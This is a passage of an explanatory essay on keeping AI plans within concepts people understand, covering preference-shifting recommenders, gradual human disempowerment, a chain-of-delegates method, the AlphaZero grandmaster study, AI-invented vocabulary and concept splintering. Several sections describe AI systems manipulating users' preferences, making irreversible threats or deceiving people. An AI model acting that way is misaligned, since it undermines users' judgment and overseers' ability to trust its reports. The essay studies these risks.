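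The experiment is only a demonstration. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which some preferences were easier to serve, so that a planning system would have an incentive to push users towards them. Real users have more complicated reasons for changing their minds. The researchers also accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

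### Drift that no AI plans

A recommender that shifts preferences is a single system whose goal its designers can change, but Kulveit and colleagues describe drift that comes from many systems at once. They argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

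If AI does the work people now do, companies and governments lose much of their reason to serve people. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies may respond less to its citizens because it depends on them less, as in some oil states. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since rich companies can influence both laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently without influence, and perhaps without basic necessities, even if every AI follows its own instructions.

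Most steps along this path would pass the determinacy rule. When a company replaces its accountants with an AI, everyone can still say who is alive, who owns the company and who has lost a job. The question "Do voters decide what the government does?" might eventually stop having a clear answer if politicians ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. But the answer is already unclear in many countries, so the question is a poor candidate for the list. And if people clearly had no influence left, the question would still have a clear answer, even though the situation would be bad.

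Counting only what each AI adds to a baseline widens the gap. Suppose 1,000 companies each hand some decisions to AIs, and together they reduce the share of major decisions that people make from 90% to 40%. Each company's AI compares its plan with a world in which the other 999 companies go ahead with theirs. By that measure, each plan lowers the share by only 0.05 percentage points, so it passes. A rule on individual plans can't prevent this unless the companies also share a limit on the total.

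Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements for setting such a limit, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. A country could record these now and limit how far they may shift, which would be an anchored comparison for a society. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without one may grow richer.

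The categories used in these measurements can also shift. If human decisions become as rare as the blue dots did, officials might start to count a decision as human just because somebody signed it. Whoever sets the floor should therefore write down examples of what counts as a human decision while such decisions are still common.

Critics doubt that the drift would go so far, or that all of it would be bad. The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It also suggests that people might deal with problems as they emerge. That is a reasonable hope for changes people can see, such as lost jobs, but a weaker one if their concepts or judgment have also shifted.

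Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have historically also organised, resisted and reversed course, so a slow slide without serious opposition is unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but resistance does not reliably correct the problem. Jedlička also expects conflict and sudden breaks, which could lead to unfamiliar situations faster than drift would.

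In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubted that the failure it describes is plausible if developers can easily align each AI with its designers' intentions. The commenter argued that people don't want to lose everything, so they would ask their AIs what was coming and what to do about it. Another critic thought power would more likely end up with a few people, since shareholders would still own the companies and receive the profits. Someone else replied that following a person's wishes doesn't guarantee a good result, because those wishes conflict. The person will want different things depending on whether an AI draws attention to a plan's benefits or its drawbacks.

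These objections make complete disempowerment seem less likely, but they don't solve the problem with a rule that checks plans one by one. A few shareholders could also end up with all the power through steps that each leave every question clear.

Much depends on whether good AI advisers help people cooperate. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve such collective problems, but wasn't certain. The author's example is a group of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to make threats they can't take back. Either way, each diplomat could follow the determinacy rule in every message, because it remains clear who is alive during an arms race.

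## Widening the range of clear questions by learning in stages

People can learn to understand more situations, even though drift can also carry them out of the ones they understand. When ventilators made it arguable whether some patients were alive, doctors could still say whether a patient's heart was beating and whether the brain was working. If those two questions replace "Is he alive?" on the list, the questions have clear answers in more situations, so an AI that follows the determinacy rule could do more without asking anyone.

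Learning can also make the rule stricter, because adding a question to the list can remove situations from the determinate range but never add any. If people learned enough about animal minds to put "Is any animal bored?" on the list, many plans that used to pass would fail. The range grows when people split an old question, as the doctors did, or decide how it applies to a hard case.

### A chain of people who each judge one day

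Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on eliciting latent knowledge includes a method for acting now on questions that nobody yet understands. In a simplified world without chance, Christiano and colleagues would have the AI do the following:

1. The AI considers many plans and predicts the world each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain people whom its user could trust with later decisions.
2. The user looks at what happens to those people over the next 24 hours and picks the one she would most like to decide for her. This person is her delegate, and is usually herself tomorrow.
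3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick from the same worlds, whom the next delegate would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Suppose the vault's owner compares two versions of herself tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door and one if it doesn't. If the second would miss a meal, she may prefer the first as her delegate. She doesn't try to work out what either choice would lead to in fifty years. She can also pick another person, for example if she is about to die or thinks that person would decide more wisely, or even a machine.

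Each person in the chain only has to judge what she understands. Today's owner can't tell whether some alien form of life matters morally, but a later delegate might be able to after many years of study. Each step slightly widens the range of questions people can usefully ask, and the owner only has to choose someone she trusts to take the next step.

A person can sometimes choose a delegate even when a question about identity has no answer. The woman whose surgeons are replacing her neurons may be unable to say whether the patient who wakes up will be her. She can still say whether she would trust that patient to make her decisions, as she might trust her sister. If she would, the later patient has some authority to continue or stop the treatment. This doesn't tell the woman whether she will survive, which she presumably cares about for its own sake.

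The method assumes that an AI can keep people safe while it gains influence for them, and that they are content to wait. Christiano and colleagues also require the AI and the people to reason about the situation at least as well as they themselves do in their report. That is a modest requirement for a powerful AI, but some of the people using it may find it hard to meet.

The method is harder to define in a world with chance, where the owner must choose among probability distributions over delegates. A delegate may also find that things have already gone wrong. If she has no food for the night, she will wish the AI had acted differently the week before, and today's AI should take that future wish into account. The AI must also answer questions such as what she would say next week if it took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are not sure this is reasonable to ask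 of an AI, and they offer the method as an illustration rather than a finished design.

### How mistakes add up

Any delegate may choose the next one badly. If the chance of a mistake is e per day, mistakes are independent, and nobody can undo one, the share of chains still on course after n days is (1 − e)ⁿ. The rates below are invented.

| Chance of a mistake each day | On course after 10 years | On course after 100 years |
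|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 69% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Real mistakes are also often reversible. People join a cult and leave it, or adopt a theory and give it up. If a chain that has gone wrong has a chance r of recovering each day, the share on course settles at r / (e + r). With a mistake every 1,000 days and recovery taking 100 days on average, about 91% of chains stay on course, however long they run. So whether later delegates can still notice mistakes may matter more than how often delegates make them. Subtle manipulation and changes that damage people's judgment are particularly dangerous because they can reduce r to almost zero.

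Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as reasonable and essentially unavoidable. Even without AI, people have to leave decisions to their future selves, each of whom has to choose well for the next. People can keep their current cautious habits, such as changing slowly. Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear whether the process ends somewhere good, but that the question is basically the same with or without AI.

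The comparison with ordinary life is only partly right. Someone who lives through ten years finds out each day how yesterday's choice turned out. An AI that predicts ten years of delegates in an afternoon gets no such corrections, and its errors about what the delegates would think are added to the mistakes the delegates would make. The AI can repeat the calculation every morning, with the real person in place of the predicted one. This removes much of the problem for anything that people can reverse, but it doesn't help if the AI has already done something permanent because of a bad prediction.

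### What chess champions learned from a program

The chain can widen the range only if people can learn concepts they don't have now, some of which might come from AI. The most direct evidence is from chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, ideas from AlphaZero. This program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

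The researchers first checked that AlphaZero's play contained something unfamiliar. They ran 17,184 positions from its games through its network, along with positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. Some other layers showed little or no difference, so the researchers searched for new ideas only in the two layers where AlphaZero's games had clearly more directions.

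To find an idea, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a small set of weights that, applied to AlphaZero's activations, scored the chosen line higher than the worse ones at every move. Each set of weights represented one candidate idea, and the positions that fitted it served as examples.

Most candidate ideas were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept only ideas that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they couldn't describe those ideas consistently better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

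Each grandmaster then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
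| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51 new ones after studying the solutions. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move left the king weak enough for White to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that idea at first, and two of the four new ones after studying the solutions.

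Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since four people is a small sample and the new puzzles may have been easier. Seeing several strange solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers checked for something like this with the weaker program, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't make the same comparison with the grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes an idea that one grandmaster failed to learn.

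Even if the grandmasters did learn the ideas, they may not have gained any new questions to ask. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one idea have in common, and they found the ideas hard to put into words. Finding the right move more often is useful to a player, but a person who has to approve a plan needs to know what she is approving. Learning is also unusually easy to check in chess, because everyone already agrees on what counts as winning, whereas no final result shows whether someone has extended the word "alive" correctly.

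### New words for machine concepts

Naming such ideas could make them easier to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar names mislead. Researchers who find a pattern in a network that roughly tracks the mood of a text tend to call it "sentiment" and then expect it to behave like the human concept. A new word would remind them that it may not. An AI's notion of "clear" may likewise differ from the human one.

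Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. In one small test, they trained a word to stand for whatever the model itself would rate as a good answer. The model rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, which suggests that it treated a refusal as a bad answer.

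Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested more words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, training them for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the examples it had learned from. The researchers then replaced each word with the model's own definition of it, which closed 83% of the gap on average. But one definition did much worse. Its word made the model use "like" very often and closed the whole gap, while the definition closed only 32%.

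The model gave a stranger explanation of a word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for synonyms, it included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A different model that had never learned the new word also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models respond to it as if it meant "brief", though no English speaker uses it that way.

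This is a warning for anyone who hopes to question an AI in a shared language. If an AI offers "intact" as a synonym for some concept of its own, the vault's owner will assume she knows what it means. Replacing a word with its definition tests whether the definition has the right effect on a model, but not whether a person understands it. To test that, the AI would teach the owner a new term from examples, much as in the chess study, and she would then have to apply it correctly to new cases.

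### Concepts that people may never learn

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the methods a neural network learns if those methods also work on cases outside its training data. They argue that understanding something involves finding a shorter description of it, and that a network can handle new cases only because it has found regularities that make such a description possible. They say the principle must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they don't claim that it has been proved.

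A description can be much shorter than the data and still be too long for a person. A machine concept that depended on 10,000 measurements at once, and had no simpler statement, would be a real regularity, but nobody could hold it in mind. The chess study doesn't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers tested people only on ideas that a weaker program could learn, and they chose some of the best chess players in the world as students.

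There is some evidence that a network's concepts become less human as it gets closer to choosing a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. People might still be able to learn what the deeper layers represent, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more things.

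People can use a concept they don't grasp if they have an instrument that detects it, just as they can rely on a smoke alarm without knowing how it works. The AI could supply a light that turns red when its 10,000-part concept applies. But the owner would have to trust the AI about when the light should turn red and why it matters, so this approach again depends on honest reporting. If a plan's most important effect on people can only be expressed in a concept they can't learn, they can't give informed approval, and the rule should treat the plan as if they had refused it.

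The delegates might decide to enlarge their own minds so that they could learn more. That would itself be an exotic transformation, and the people who had to approve it wouldn't yet have the concepts it was meant to give them. They might still have good reason to agree, as a child has good reason to go to school. But a child can see many adults who went to school and seem to be all right, while the people approving the first such change would have no similar examples.

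### An AI that extends the concepts itself

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal on low-impact AI, wants the AI to do more of the work of extending concepts. He says a concept has "splintered" when an AI moves to a more detailed model of the world and finds several versions of the concept that fit all the old cases but differ on new ones.

One example is a robot that has to count certain objects in a factory. At first, all the objects it meets are either smooth red cubes or furry blue eggs, so it makes no difference whether it counts the red ones or the smooth ones. Then a furry red cube arrives. Nothing in the robot's instructions settles whether it should count this object. Let R be the old goal, and let q match each detailed situation with the simpler one it used to count as. A new goal R* is an extension of R if

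R*(s) = R(q(s)) for every detailed situation s that matches an old one.

Counting red objects and counting smooth ones both satisfy this. So does counting every red object except the new cube, and a similar rule exists for any new object. Armstrong therefore says that a goal splinters only if at least two simple, natural extensions disagree, but he doesn't define "simple" exactly. He and Levinstein had met the same difficulty before, when they found no easy way to make an AI reject artificial versions of "low impact".

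Armstrong thinks human concepts splinter too. People once used "honour" for reputation, honesty, chastity and a readiness for revenge, and may have thought of it as a single thing. "Happiness" could also splinter. A happy person today usually has friends, good health and a continuous sense of who they are, but future technology could separate these.

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is usually at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" only become different goals when someone moves it. Experiments with the game show that a program can find both interpretations and keep considering both. But the designers clearly preferred one from the start, so the game doesn't test what an AI should do when people have no settled view.

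Armstrong treats these two situations differently. If people have a preference they haven't fully expressed, the AI should ask them about it, and a good time to ask is when its goal splinters. If their preferences are themselves undefined, asking isn't enough, and the AI needs a way to resolve the ambiguity, which it might learn from how people have extended their moral ideas in the past. Until then, the AI should be cautious, and the more its goal has splintered, the more cautious it should be. One way to be cautious is to judge each plan by the extension that rates it worst, as Alice's robot did with lava.

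The case of the woman with the brain disease shows what learning in stages could add to the determinacy rule. Suppose "alive" can be naturally extended in two ways, one that requires her original neurons and another that requires only a brain that carries on her thoughts.

| Plan | Alive if original neurons are required | Alive if continued thought is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No | No |
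| Gradual replacement | No | Yes |

Treating her and leaving her to die tie when judged by their worst cases. But the treatment is never worse and is better on one extension, so the AI has a reason to recommend it without deciding what "alive" means. This reasoning depends on which extensions the AI lists. If the result might be a machine that feels nothing and deceives her children, some people would consider that worse than a death, and the treatment would no longer be at least as good on every view. The AI should therefore present the comparison to her as advice and let her decide.

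The approach is practical because it doesn't require perfect definitions. People don't have complete definitions either, and they usually manage by extending a concept just far enough to cover the next case. Armstrong would also have an AI avoid distant, ambiguous situations by default, so his approach partly overlaps with the determinacy rule. He points out that people needn't work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one.

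Noticing that a concept has splintered is still difficult. One reader gave the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs. The program may then call a white cat a dog without changing its model, so an AI that checks only for changes in its model would miss the problem. The same reader doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. That is true, but even a small failure rate is dangerous when a planner searches for the cases a detector misses.

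The approach also starts from a partial translation between the old and new models. Christiano and colleagues point out that this translation would already be enough to answer their narrow questions. They regard splintering as the other half of the translation problem and set it aside. An AI without an honest translator could extend the concept of "diamond" sensibly and still be wrong about whether the object on the pedestal is a fake.

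### Finding an answer or choosing one

Sometimes a concept's purpose determines how to extend it. The post on automated ontology identification gives the example of an experienced foreign pilot who arrives at a paragliding event without a local licence. Suppose the organisers admit only qualified pilots, and until now they have just checked licences. If the requirement is meant to keep out people who can't fly safely, they can look at the pilot's record, watch a short flight and let the pilot take part. Nobody had decided in advance that such a person would count as qualified, but once the purpose is clear, it is mostly a factual question about the pilot.

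Suppose the licence also satisfies an insurer, who won't pay for accidents involving anyone without one. The two purposes now lead to different answers. Further tests of the pilot's skill won't resolve this, so the organisers have to decide how much each purpose matters or split the rule in two.

People probably use "alive" for more purposes than "qualified pilot". They use it to decide who inherits a house, whether a family should grieve, whether anybody is there to feel pain, and who may sign a consent form. Ordinarily, one answer settles all of these questions. After gradual neural replacement, the patient might reasonably keep her house even though her brother feels that he has lost her. Some of these questions, such as whether the patient feels pain, may have answers that people could discover, while others look more like choices.

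Armstrong takes a similar view of happiness. He thinks people will choose, rather than discover, whether someone with no continuous identity could be happy. He adds that some choices are plainly worse than others, since a statue of a smiling person shouldn't count as happy under any definition.

The distinction affects what counts as a mistake in the chain of delegates. Two careful chains that reach opposite views can't both be right if there is an answer to discover, but both may have gone well if people are choosing. In that case, the calculation of how many stay "on course" has no single course to measure against. An AI could predict several chains that start from the same person and differ in accidental ways, such as which books she reads first. If the chains disagree about a plan, the AI has a good reason to wait. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the chains might share a blind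 spot or a persuasive adviser.

Whether the last delegate would discover a fact or make a choice also affects what the AI may do before people have finished learning. If she would discover a fact, a good enough prediction of her answer is useful evidence, like a forecast of what an experiment will find. But if she would make a choice, a prediction doesn't have the authority of the choice itself. Acting on the prediction is fairly harmless when the AI is only saving money or keeping options open for her. But the AI should not treat a later delegate's expected approval as permission to replace anyone's neurons. The people affected have to learn enough themselves to give or refuse their own approval.
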